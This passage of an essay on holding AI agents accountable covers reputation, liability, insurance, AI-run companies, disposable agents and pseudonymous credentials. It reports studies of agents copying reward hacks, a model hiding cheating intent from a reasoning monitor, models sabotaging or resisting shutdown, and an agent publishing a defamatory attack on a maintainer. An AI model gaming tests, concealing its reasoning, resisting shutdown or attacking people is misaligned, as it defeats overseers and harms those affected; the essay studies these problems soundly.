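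After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It also updated a description of its own reputation and could gossip about its partner to others. The table gives the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs of each game.

| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment game |
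|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't show what caused them. An agent with a poor reputation could lose partners, but it could also draw on a written description of its own standing, and a text like that may prompt a model to behave well even when nothing is at stake. The agents also could not take a new name or erase anyone's notes. Their weights never changed, so whatever they learned was in those notes.

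Ren and colleagues cite Akata and co-authors, who found that language models playing repeated games often responded to a single betrayal by refusing to cooperate ever again. With the payoffs above, an agent that cheats such a model gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one half. A model that retaliates like this can therefore deter others. But the finding doesn't show that a model behaves better after being punished itself. Permanent retaliation also gives an agent that made an honest mistake no chance to restore cooperation.

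Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents will respond to legal penalties because they already adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by switching tools when one is too slow. In their online simulation, readers can vary the legal consequences and watch real models change their decisions. The demonstration is useful, but a model that takes account of a penalty stated in its instructions may not do so when it has to discover the penalty.

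### When other agents see the punishment

A penalty can also improve the behavior of other agents that see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 relevant experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent could write code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

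Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could read a shared file that listed their teammates' submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Punishing the cheat helped only somewhat. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate responsible. This reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, 59 also cheated, although it was nearly always marked as rejected.

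A likely reason is that agents could learn from the file how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and rejecting a cheat does not remove that information. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. In the meantime, a registry should not publish how a cheat works. If the freight agent found a way to fake delivery confirmations, its page should include that fact but not the method.

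Warnings worked better, especially early ones. When the file gave no verdict on the cheat, a message from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But in a separate experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning if the file marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it gave no verdict. A marketplace should therefore withhold approval of a job until it has finished its checks, because a later correction may not undo the effect of the approval.

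The results also depended on the model. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model in the study cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A marketplace can't assume a penalty that restrains agents running on one model will restrain those running on another.

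These experiments don't settle whether a penalty works on the agent that receives it. A teammate received the penalty, and the agents reading about it had no deposit, customers or future income to lose.

### How long a lesson lasts

An agent's improvement within one conversation may not carry over to later ones. Vaid tested how long a bad habit lasted by giving agents a second problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

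So most of the bad influence disappeared with the conversation. A good influence might disappear the same way, though Vaid did not test that. How long the freight agent remembers its fifty wrong dates will depend on where someone stores the lesson.

| Where the lesson is | Who puts it there | How long it lasts | Whose conduct it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working text of a conversation | The agent's software, as events happen | Until the conversation ends or the software condenses it | One instance |
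| Memory or instructions | The agent or its operator | Until someone edits or deletes it | Every instance that loads those files |
| Weights | The developer, by retraining | Usually until a later release | Every agent that moves to the retrained model |
| The operator's procedures | The operator | As long as the operator follows them | All of that operator's agents |

Retraining affects the most agents, but the developer learns from the failure and decides what to do about it. The freight agent can't retrain itself, and its operator usually can't retrain a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer may never hear about fifty late lorries at one small company.

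Retraining can also teach the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. A model trained not to misread dates in freight bookings might still misread them on customs forms. Worse, a model can learn to hide its misconduct. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and co-authors in which researchers penalized a model in training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

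Operators can most dependably prevent repeated errors by changing their own procedures. After an agent gets fifty pickup dates wrong, the operator can add ordinary code that rejects any pickup more than a week away unless a human confirms it. This works whether or not the model has learned anything, and it keeps working if the agent's memory is wiped or its weights are changed. Penalties should therefore fall mainly on the people and companies that can change these procedures.

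### What the law can reach today

No court can fine the freight agent, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Its operator is the obvious defendant. A shipper with a contract for a lorry on 4 March can sue the operator for breach if the lorry comes on 3 April, and usually doesn't have to show which part of the software went wrong.

Operators have tried to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong fare advice from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

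People who have no contract with the operator face a harder task. If one of the misdirected lorries blocks a road and causes a crash, the victims would generally have to prove that the operator was careless, for instance by testing the new model too little. The agent's track record could help them, because an operator whose page already showed forty misread dates would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen another.

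A careful operator may not be liable to the people its AI agent harms. Arbel and colleagues compare this with employment, where the victim of a rogue worker can at least sue the worker. When an AI agent takes the worker's place, the victim has nobody else on the operator's side to sue.

The victim might turn to the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened candidates for employers. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury or damage caused by a defect without proving carelessness. Companies cannot claim, and the directive does not cover property used only for business, so it might help someone injured in the crash but won't help a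 shipping company with a spoiled load.

Anyone who sues a developer must also show that the model was at fault, and the developer can reply that the operator wrote poor instructions. The operator's own claim against the developer is weak, because the developer's standard terms usually limit its liability to customers. A log of the configuration used for each job would help a court divide the blame.

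Platforms are often the hardest parties to sue, even when they are easier to find than anyone else involved. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A freight marketplace that handles the money is closer to the harm, and it can withhold a fee, refund a shipper or close an account on the day a load goes missing, while a lawsuit might take years.

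### What registration, contracts and insurance add

Legal liability does little for victims if they can't find the defendant or the defendant can't pay. Arbel and colleagues note that the person behind an agent may be dead, in another country or out of money. Registration helps a victim find the operator, but the operator may still be unable to pay.

A contract can fill some gaps in the law. The freight marketplace could require every operator to pay for lost loads whether or not it was careless, to accept the marketplace's logs as evidence, and to let an arbitrator decide small claims within a week. However, a contract binds only those who agree to it, so it doesn't help people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian or someone the agent has lied about.

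Insurance can protect strangers too, and it changes the incentives of operators with little to lose. Suppose an operator has £5,000 and runs a one-in-ten risk each year of destroying loads worth £1 million. Extra checks costing £8,000 would remove the risk, and they are worthwhile because the expected damage is £100,000 a year. But the operator can lose only its £5,000, so its own expected loss is £500, and it won't pay for the checks. If the marketplace requires insurance and the insurer can verify the checks, the operator's premium will be roughly £100,000 without them and very little with them, which gives it a good reason to pay for them.

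An insurer would also base its price on the track record. If the average failed booking costs £2,000, an agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of jobs costs about £10 per job to insure, before the insurer's expenses and profit. After a change of model, an insurer that gave the old record a weight of one tenth would expect a failure rate of about 1 per cent and charge about £20. The operator could lower the price by rerunning old jobs on the new model. The insurer would also have a reason to look for operators hiding behind new names, because it would pay for their next failures.

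A fully insured operator might be careless until its premium goes up, so the policy should require the operator to pay the first part of each loss. A more serious problem is that agents running on the same weights can fail together. If 1,000 insured agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a large claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in their shared model makes all 1,000 fail, the average is still ten, but the insurer faces either no claims or 1,000. It would have to hold far larger reserves or limit how many agents it covers on any one model.

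Operators' existing insurance policies may not cover harm caused by their agents. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell separate cover, but they have few past claims to base their prices on.

### When the responsible person fades away

All these remedies depend on someone being responsible for the agent. Hu and colleagues expect this to become less true as agents gain independence. It helps to distinguish three stages of this change.

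The freight agent is at the first stage. Its operator is a known company that chose the model, wrote the instructions and can turn the agent off, so liability works much as it does for any other business tool.

At the second stage, a person is still responsible on paper but controls very little. In Arbel and colleagues' hypothetical, the homeowner whose assistant used a neighbour's network had only tapped "Yes" when the assistant offered to improve the connection. The assistant then made seventeen copies of itself and brought in agents from other companies. Fining the homeowner might discourage people from using such assistants, but it wouldn't make the assistants much safer. The company that sells the assistant could stop it from joining unfamiliar networks, so the company should bear more of the cost.

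At the third stage, nobody is responsible. An owner might die or lose interest while the agent keeps earning money and paying for its own server. A victim would then have nobody to sue, and a bad record would give no human a reason to intervene.

There seems to be no reliable count of such agents, but they are probably rare, because an agent needs computing power and somebody normally has an account with the company that supplies it. Some apparently independent agents also turn out to have people behind them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Other agents may have owners who can't be found.

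For now, the more common problem is probably that an agent has an operator who stays anonymous or denies involvement. One aim of Ramil and colleagues' identity scheme is to prevent such denials. A human signs the agent's permission with a cryptographic key and so cannot plausibly disown it later. This works only if somebody has checked whose key it is, and only on sites that reject agents without such a permission.

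### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The MJ Rathbun affair is a good test of how much a victim can find out. Using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, the agent submitted a small speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh refused the code, and the agent's blog post accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

Some of this was easy to trace, since anyone could see the account, the rejected code and the post. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that the account's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh later reviewed the agent's public activity and found that it had published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. One person is unlikely to have typed for 59 hours, so this is good evidence that most of the activity was automated, but it doesn't show whether a human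 suggested the post.

The public evidence did not reveal who ran the agent or which model wrote the attack. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists an unknown deployer and an unknown language model. It also lists the agent, MJ Rathbun, as one of the deployers, which is odd but reflects how little anyone knew about the person in charge.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator said they had not ordered the post or read it before publication, and The Decoder reports that they apologized to Shambaugh. With the agent deleted and its GitHub account inactive, nothing on record would count against the operator's next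 agent.

Shambaugh, on the other hand, was the one person involved who couldn't easily change his name, and the agent's attack damaged his reputation. He estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, particularly when they had followed a link straight to its post, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. He also pointed out that correcting a false claim takes far more effort than making one.

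A second falsehood from the same affair had a different outcome. Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article about the attack that contained quotations an AI had made up, then withdrew it. AI produced false text in both the attack and the article, but only Ars Technica had a reputation to protect. It had a known publisher, editors whom Shambaugh could contact, and readers it wanted to keep.

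A court might have been able to identify Rathbun's operator. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over account details. GitHub and the several model providers the operator used may each have had an email address, a payment record or an internet address. But such a case could cost far more than a volunteer would want to spend over a blog post, and he might still have to prove that the operator was at fault.

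GitHub's terms already allow an automated account only if a human registers it, gives a valid email address and accepts responsibility for what it does. But an email address rarely identifies its owner. GitHub could ask for stronger proof of identity from the operators of agents that contact strangers, and keep their names private unless a court asked for them, though honest hobbyists would lose some privacy.

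The evidence suggests that the agent kept running because its operator neglected it, although the affair is sometimes taken as a sign that agents are escaping human control. The operator could have shut the agent down at any time but left it running for six days after the attack. An operator who had faced a fine, or even public embarrassment, would probably have checked on it sooner.

### Companies owned by humans and run by AIs

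Arbel and colleagues want a solution that also works when the human behind an agent has little control. It has to provide thin identification, which traces an agent to a human, and thick identification, which distinguishes agents from one another.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities and publicly record any sale of ownership. This would solve the thin problem of identifying the humans behind an AI, much as a company register does.

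Each A-corp would have a secret cryptographic key. An AI that held the key could spend the company's money and make agreements for it. It could also issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to view network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. A bank would check a permission against a public registry without needing to know which model or instance was using it. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as the company's act. If the freight agent were an A-corp, it couldn't avoid paying for a lost load by blaming a subagent that no longer existed.

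The thick problem is harder, because outsiders can't tell which AIs share a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect ownership of property to sort this out, through an argument they call the resource constraint thesis:

1. An AI needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and without computing power it can't run at all.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, so a court can take them away.
3. The AI that holds the key therefore has a reason to avoid lawsuits, and to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals.
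4. A-corps that choose badly will waste their money and close, so the survivors will tend to be companies whose AIs work towards the same ends.

In one example, an AI instructed to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another instance of the same model, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. If the first AI shared full control, the second might spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. The first could instead let the second research taxis to the airport, and grant it more powers as it proved reliable. After many such decisions, the company should behave like a single agent with stable goals, and a fine would set back the AIs best able to prevent another offence.

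### Whether ownership would make an AI company behave

Arbel and colleagues say their argument requires only that an AI act as if it were pursuing a goal and recognize that losing money would get in the way, not that it have feelings. This is a good answer to the charge that they treat software like a person, but it is an open question whether current agents look far enough ahead. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, lost money, then got better results after the company changed its model, instructions and tools. The improvement is evidence that a human operator can learn from losses, but it doesn't show that an agent can.

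It is also unclear what an AI would treat as its own loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told no other copy existed and they would never run again. Similar changes in wording might also affect how a model reacts to its company going bankrupt.

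Competition would remove A-corps that run out of money, but not necessarily those that break the law. Suppose an A-corp gains £1,000 each time it cheats a customer, and one time in ten it is caught and pays £5,000 in damages. It makes an average profit of £500 per offence, so it will outlast honest rivals. Damages would have to exceed £10,000 for cheating to lose money.

A-corp owners could also limit their losses, because Arbel and colleagues would normally give them limited liability. A victim could take what the company owns but not the owner's house. An owner might withdraw the profits every week, leaving the A-corp with almost no money, and start another when somebody sued. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already pursue owners who keep too little money in a company or use it for fraud, and they would accept stricter rules if these proved inadequate. Compulsory insurance would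 be a simpler safeguard, because the victim wouldn't have to prove anything about the owner's finances.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank, makes a related objection to legal personhood for AI, warning that AI companies could use it to escape liability for the harm their systems cause. Arbel and colleagues would still let victims sue a developer that had carelessly built a dangerous model. But a law creating A-corps would need to make that right explicit, or developers would have a strong incentive to argue that only the A-corp should pay.

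The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) for banning businesses run by algorithms altogether. He expected them to be useful mainly for crime, and he doubted that regulation would work because they could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could refuse unregistered agents access to large markets and to computing power. That would work against agents that need American customers or big data centers, but much less well against agents that run on a laptop.

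A patient AI might also behave well until it had enough money to be dangerous, and an A-corp would let it save openly. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court can see and seize money in a registered company, while an AI without one would seek resources less visibly. They add that other A-corps would benefit from a stable legal order and help to defend it. The point about visibility is convincing for gradual misconduct, but seizing assets afterwards doesn't help if the first serious offence is a catastrophe.

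Some worry that AI companies would end up owning much of the economy. The authors reply that governments could tax these companies and share out the proceeds. This depends on voters keeping enough political power to insist on it, and critics fear that voters would lose that power too.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the same three scholars, discusses a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI wide access to financial, economic and political systems. The scholars think he has a point about this bill, which makes a company pay for the harm its agents cause but includes no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. A victim might be entitled to compensation but unable to find out which company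 owed it.

Registration would also have to be compulsory, as Arbel and colleagues accept. They would require agents to present A-corp credentials in important transactions and businesses to check them, possibly starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. A voluntary scheme would not have helped Shambaugh, because Rathbun's operator had no customers asking for credentials and no reason to volunteer a name.

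The freight agent doesn't need an A-corp. Its operator is already a company that shippers can sue, and the marketplace can require the operator to carry insurance. An A-corp would be most useful for an agent that handles its own money and makes decisions its owner can't realistically supervise. Even then, whoever licensed it should first test whether the agent takes more care when its company's money is at risk.

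## Deciding when an agent should be disposable

An operator can start a fresh copy of an agent for one task, give it a temporary password and an empty memory, and delete it when the task ends. Ratings and penalties can't work directly on a copy that exists for ten minutes. But some of the dangers that registries and marketplaces guard against, such as stolen keys and planted memories, shrink when an agent keeps less.

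### Credentials that soon expire

A credential, such as a password or a key, is what an agent presents to show that it is allowed to act. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, points out that someone can steal an agent's credentials or abuse its tools without changing the model. The damage depends on what the credential allows and how long it works.

Suppose the freight agent's key is valid for a year and a thief copies it on a random day. Unless someone notices, the thief can use it for six months on average. If the agent instead gets a new key every hour and the old one expires, the average falls to 30 minutes. Unlike revocation, expiry doesn't require anyone to detect the theft or warn the shippers.

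A credential can also cover a single job. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system in which an organization keeps a lasting record of who may do what, and each transaction gets a single-use credential. Before issuing one, the system checks that the agent's authority is still current and reserves the money from the agent's total allowance, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the last £400. Someone who stole the credential for a £400 booking could do little except make that booking.

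The operator still needs a long-lived system to issue these credentials, and a thief who broke into it could make new ones. The operator can at least keep that system on one well-guarded machine, away from agents that read strangers' messages. It should also log every credential it issues. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) criticizes existing session tokens as too hard to audit afterwards.

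### Memory that starts clean

If an agent saves what it reads, false or hostile content can get into its memory and influence every later job. Wiping the memory removes this content even if nobody has found it. Suppose the freight agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of saving something harmful. After a year, there is a 31 per cent chance that its memory contains at least one such entry. If the operator restores a clean memory every morning, the chance on any given day stays at 0.1 per cent.

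A fresh start can also remove bad habits. In Vaid's experiments, most of the bad influence of a successful cheat disappeared when a new agent took over.

Wiping an agent doesn't help if it reads the same hostile website again the next day, or if someone has altered the clean copy. The operator therefore has to protect that copy and check any note before adding it.

### Faults that only a new model can fix

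An operator can add checks to catch misread dates, but removing the fault itself usually requires a new model. Developers can still study the old model if they keep its weights.

A reputation scheme can discourage operators from replacing a faulty model. In the earlier insurance example, changing the model added £10 to the price of each job. Over 2,000 jobs, the operator would pay an extra £20,000, which might tempt it to keep a model with a known fault. An operator that never expected to keep the agent's record would not have this reason to delay the change. Tests on old jobs can reduce the extra cost.

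### Activities that nobody can link

Agents often have information about why their users want something. Flanagan contrasts a list of airline websites someone visited with the instructions they might give an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine what they each learn about the user.

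A shared identifier can quickly expose someone by linking facts about them. Suppose that in a city of a million people, one in 1,000 has a certain illness and one in 500 works for a certain company. A pharmacy that knows only about the illness has 1,000 candidates, and a recruiter that knows only the employer has 2,000. If the illness and the employer are unrelated, linking the two facts leaves about two candidates.

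Using a separate identity for each service prevents this particular link. It doesn't hide the user's network address, payment card or delivery address, so it protects only people who also use different details for each service.

### Whether a disposable agent is easier to switch off

An agent that doesn't expect to continue might be easier to correct or switch off, since it would seem to have nothing to lose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the aim as building agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances and don't try to prevent the request.

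Theory gives only limited support to the idea that disposability helps. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests, summarizes long-standing arguments that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. These arguments apply to short-lived agents too, since an agent that will exist for ten minutes can't finish a booking if someone switches it off after five.

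A short life reduces an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each completed job and loses 5 points by resisting. It scores higher by stopping if it has three jobs left, but by resisting if it has a thousand. Without the penalty, a single unfinished job would be enough to make resisting worthwhile.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general result about agents that maximize a single running total of reward. In its model, an agent receives no reward after it switches off and can get more than usual by tampering with its rewards. No single reward function satisfies all five standard requirements for a correctable agent across every situation of this kind. The result covers both patient agents and those that care little about the future. But language models may not behave like reward maximizers, so experiments are better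 evidence about current agents.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated human left the agent to make a decision that would serve its principal but would usually get the agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26 per cent of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

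The agents resisted less when they had less to lose. In matched scenarios, they blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of runs when it meant permanent deletion and in 12 per cent when it meant a restricted mode that kept their data. This supports the idea that stakes matter, but it is also a problem for disposable agents, because they face deletion every time and calling them disposable doesn't make a model treat deletion as harmless.

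Resistance to deletion also depended on what the agent was storing. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An operator that wants to be able to delete an agent should therefore never let it hold the only copy of anything.

Agents sometimes resisted even when their own survival wasn't at stake. In another comparison, agents resisted a cost cut in 51 per cent of runs when it would remove the agent and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary tool. Making an agent disposable can't prevent this kind of resistance, because the agent is protecting the work.

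Training can also give an agent a stake in continuing to operate. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own operation as worth preserving. These models argued against shutdown by citing accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work, all of which a long-lived agent has more of.

Even neutral statements about what a model is can have this effect. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* reports training five open models on such statements, none of which mentioned wanting to survive. The researchers then asked whether the models would approve of being shut down and replaced, and whether they would approve of an unnecessary copy of themselves.

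| What training told the model it was | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model | Approved copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added training) | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| This running instance | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% |

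Models that identified with a single running instance, which is the most natural way to describe a disposable agent, were the least willing to be replaced. The other models were more willing to give up one copy, but they were also about three times as likely as the untrained models to approve making more copies. The models were answering hypothetical questions, and nobody knows whether they would act the same way with real tools. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that telling an agent it is temporary will make it more cooperative.

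The best evidence for disposability is that resistance less often succeeded when the shutdown was already scheduled. When agents in the matched scenarios had to carry out the unwelcome step themselves, 82 per cent of the cases of resistance ended with the step not done. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, fewer than half ended that way. An expiring credential works in this second way. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its permission lapses whether or not the agent agrees.

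### What each choice costs other people

A lasting identity helps established agents keep out better ones. The freight agent's Beta score is 99.45 per cent. A newcomer would have to complete 180 jobs without a failure to match that, and shippers who sort by score may never give it the first one. Thieves also gain more from stealing a trusted identity than a new one.

People who operate agents also lose some privacy. A public record of every job shows shippers which agents are reliable, but it may also show competitors who the operator's customers are. If a person runs an agent for private errands, the record is largely an account of that person's daily life.

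Disposable agents have different drawbacks. When MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's machine, the deletion also destroyed any logs stored only there, which might have settled whether a human ordered the attack on Shambaugh. An operator with something to hide can describe the same deletion as good security practice.

Agents without memory also repeat mistakes. Suppose 2 per cent of the freight agent's 2,000 jobs would go to a haulier whose lorries are smaller than advertised. An agent that starts every job with an empty memory would book 40 loads that don't fit, while one that saves a note after the first failure would book only one. Customers also have reason to suspect any agent with no visible past, so it would have to accept the worse terms given to newcomers on every job.

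### Throwaway copies under a lasting operator

The freight company can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own identity and discarding the copies that do the work. For each job, it would start a fresh copy from a tested configuration and load a short file of checked notes about hauliers. It would give the copy a credential that covers one booking up to a fixed price and expires that evening. The copy would write its log to a system where it can't edit past entries. After the delivery, the marketplace would add the result and the configuration used to the company's page.

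If the copy hires a subagent, it should pass on only part of its own authority. *AI Identity* describes this as a rule that each step in a chain of delegation must narrow the permitted actions. The review found no standard in use for checking a chain with several steps, so the marketplace may have to limit bookings to one subagent.

Everyone still has to trust the company. It could delete an embarrassing log, add a bad note to the shared file, or lose the system that issues credentials. The marketplace should therefore keep its own copy of the log until the complaint period ends. This design works well for a company that already trades under its own name, but it protects a private individual much less because every disposable agent can be traced to the same person.

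### One certificate in a sealed envelope

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way for people to keep a record without using their real names. Each person gets one pseudonym per "arena", such as a single auction site or a group of support forums, and can never replace it.

An intermediary issues these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers without learning who holds which one. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. Suppose Alice wants to run a freight agent under a pseudonym:

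1. Alice already has a cryptographic key tied to her real identity. She creates a new pair of keys for her pseudonym, a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking them.
2. She disguises the new public key by multiplying it by a random number. This is like sealing a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
3. She signs the request with her real key and sends it to the intermediary.
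4. The intermediary confirms that the request is from Alice and that she has never had a certificate for this arena. It then signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
5. Alice removes the disguise. She now has a certificate for her new public key, which the intermediary has signed but never seen.
6. She shows the certificate to the marketplace and signs her agent's messages with the new private key.

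An example with small numbers shows why the signature remains valid after the disguise is removed. Suppose the intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

Alice's new public key is 5. She picks the random number 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The intermediary sees only the 7 and signs it, which gives 28. Alice divides 28 by her random number and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the intermediary's secret exponent.

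Shippers could then distrust any pseudonym without a certificate and trust newcomers who have one. If Alice cheats, she can't get a second certificate, so shippers no longer have to suspect that honest newcomers are old cheats.

Alice doesn't have to trust the intermediary to keep her pseudonym secret, unless the intermediary can link it to her by timing. If she is the only applicant on Tuesday and a new pseudonym appears on Wednesday, the intermediary can guess that it is hers. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using a new pseudonym.

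The marketplace has to trust the intermediary to issue only one certificate per person. Each arena can have only one intermediary, unless rivals share their lists of applicants. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job and auditing the winner. The intermediary would also need a different signing key for each arena because it can't read what it signs. Otherwise, an applicant could request a certificate for one arena and use it in another.

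The method fails if Alice borrows her brother's real identity to get a second certificate. She also can't recover from losing her private key, because the intermediary can't tell which pseudonym to cancel, and giving her another would break the rule.

The size of the arena matters too. If one pseudonym covers every freight marketplace, a thief can't escape its record by moving to another one, but anyone can follow an honest operator across all of them. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller who might not want to use the same name for sex toys and children's toys.

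### A party once a year

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, argue that people escape accountability online because their identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They compare the internet to a masked ball. The hosts can throw out a rude guest without removing his mask, but if they admit latecomers, he can change costume and come back in.

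In their scheme, people attend a local "pseudonym party" on the same day each year, without having to give their names. Each attendee gets a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off and a paper certificate with a login name and password. Since a person can be in only one place at a time, nobody should get two certificates.

When Alice joins a website, it sends her to a server run by the party's organizers, where she logs in with her certificate. The server then sends her back to the website, which allows only one account per certificate. If she breaks the rules, the website can block her until the next year's party. She then gets a second chance, which Friedman and Resnick's scheme does not offer, but a thief willing to wait can also get a new name every year.

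In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, the intermediary knows Alice's name but not her pseudonym. The party's server doesn't have her name, but it can link all her pseudonyms to the same certificate, so she has to trust the organizers to keep that link secret.

Websites also have to trust the organizers, who could print extra certificates or build a back door into the server. Ford and Strauss suggest that local groups inspect one another, much as election officials do. They expect costs similar to those of elections, which are typically $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

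They leave other problems open. Someone who is ill on the day may have to wait a year, and a rich person could pay a crowd to attend and then collect their certificates. A thief who expected to make £1,000 from each identity could pay each person £100 for the afternoon and still profit.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version of these ideas. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link the holder's activities on different services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

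To enroll, Alice gives the issuer evidence that depends on the offline world, such as a passport or an in-person visit. When she joins the freight marketplace, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid credential without revealing it. Her device can also produce a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she returns there but differs everywhere else. The credential expires, or she has to confirm it regularly, so a stolen one doesn't work forever.

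Each person gets only one of these credentials, because there is no obvious way to count agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), on trust between agents and blockchains, notes that an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on its model, operator and declared capabilities. Alice could use her credential to vouch for several agents. If one of those agents caused harm and she did nothing about it, the marketplace could suspend her credential, and she couldn't vouch for any other agent there. Adler and colleagues expect that people with trustworthy agents will use the credentials voluntarily, and that customers will then become suspicious of agents without one.

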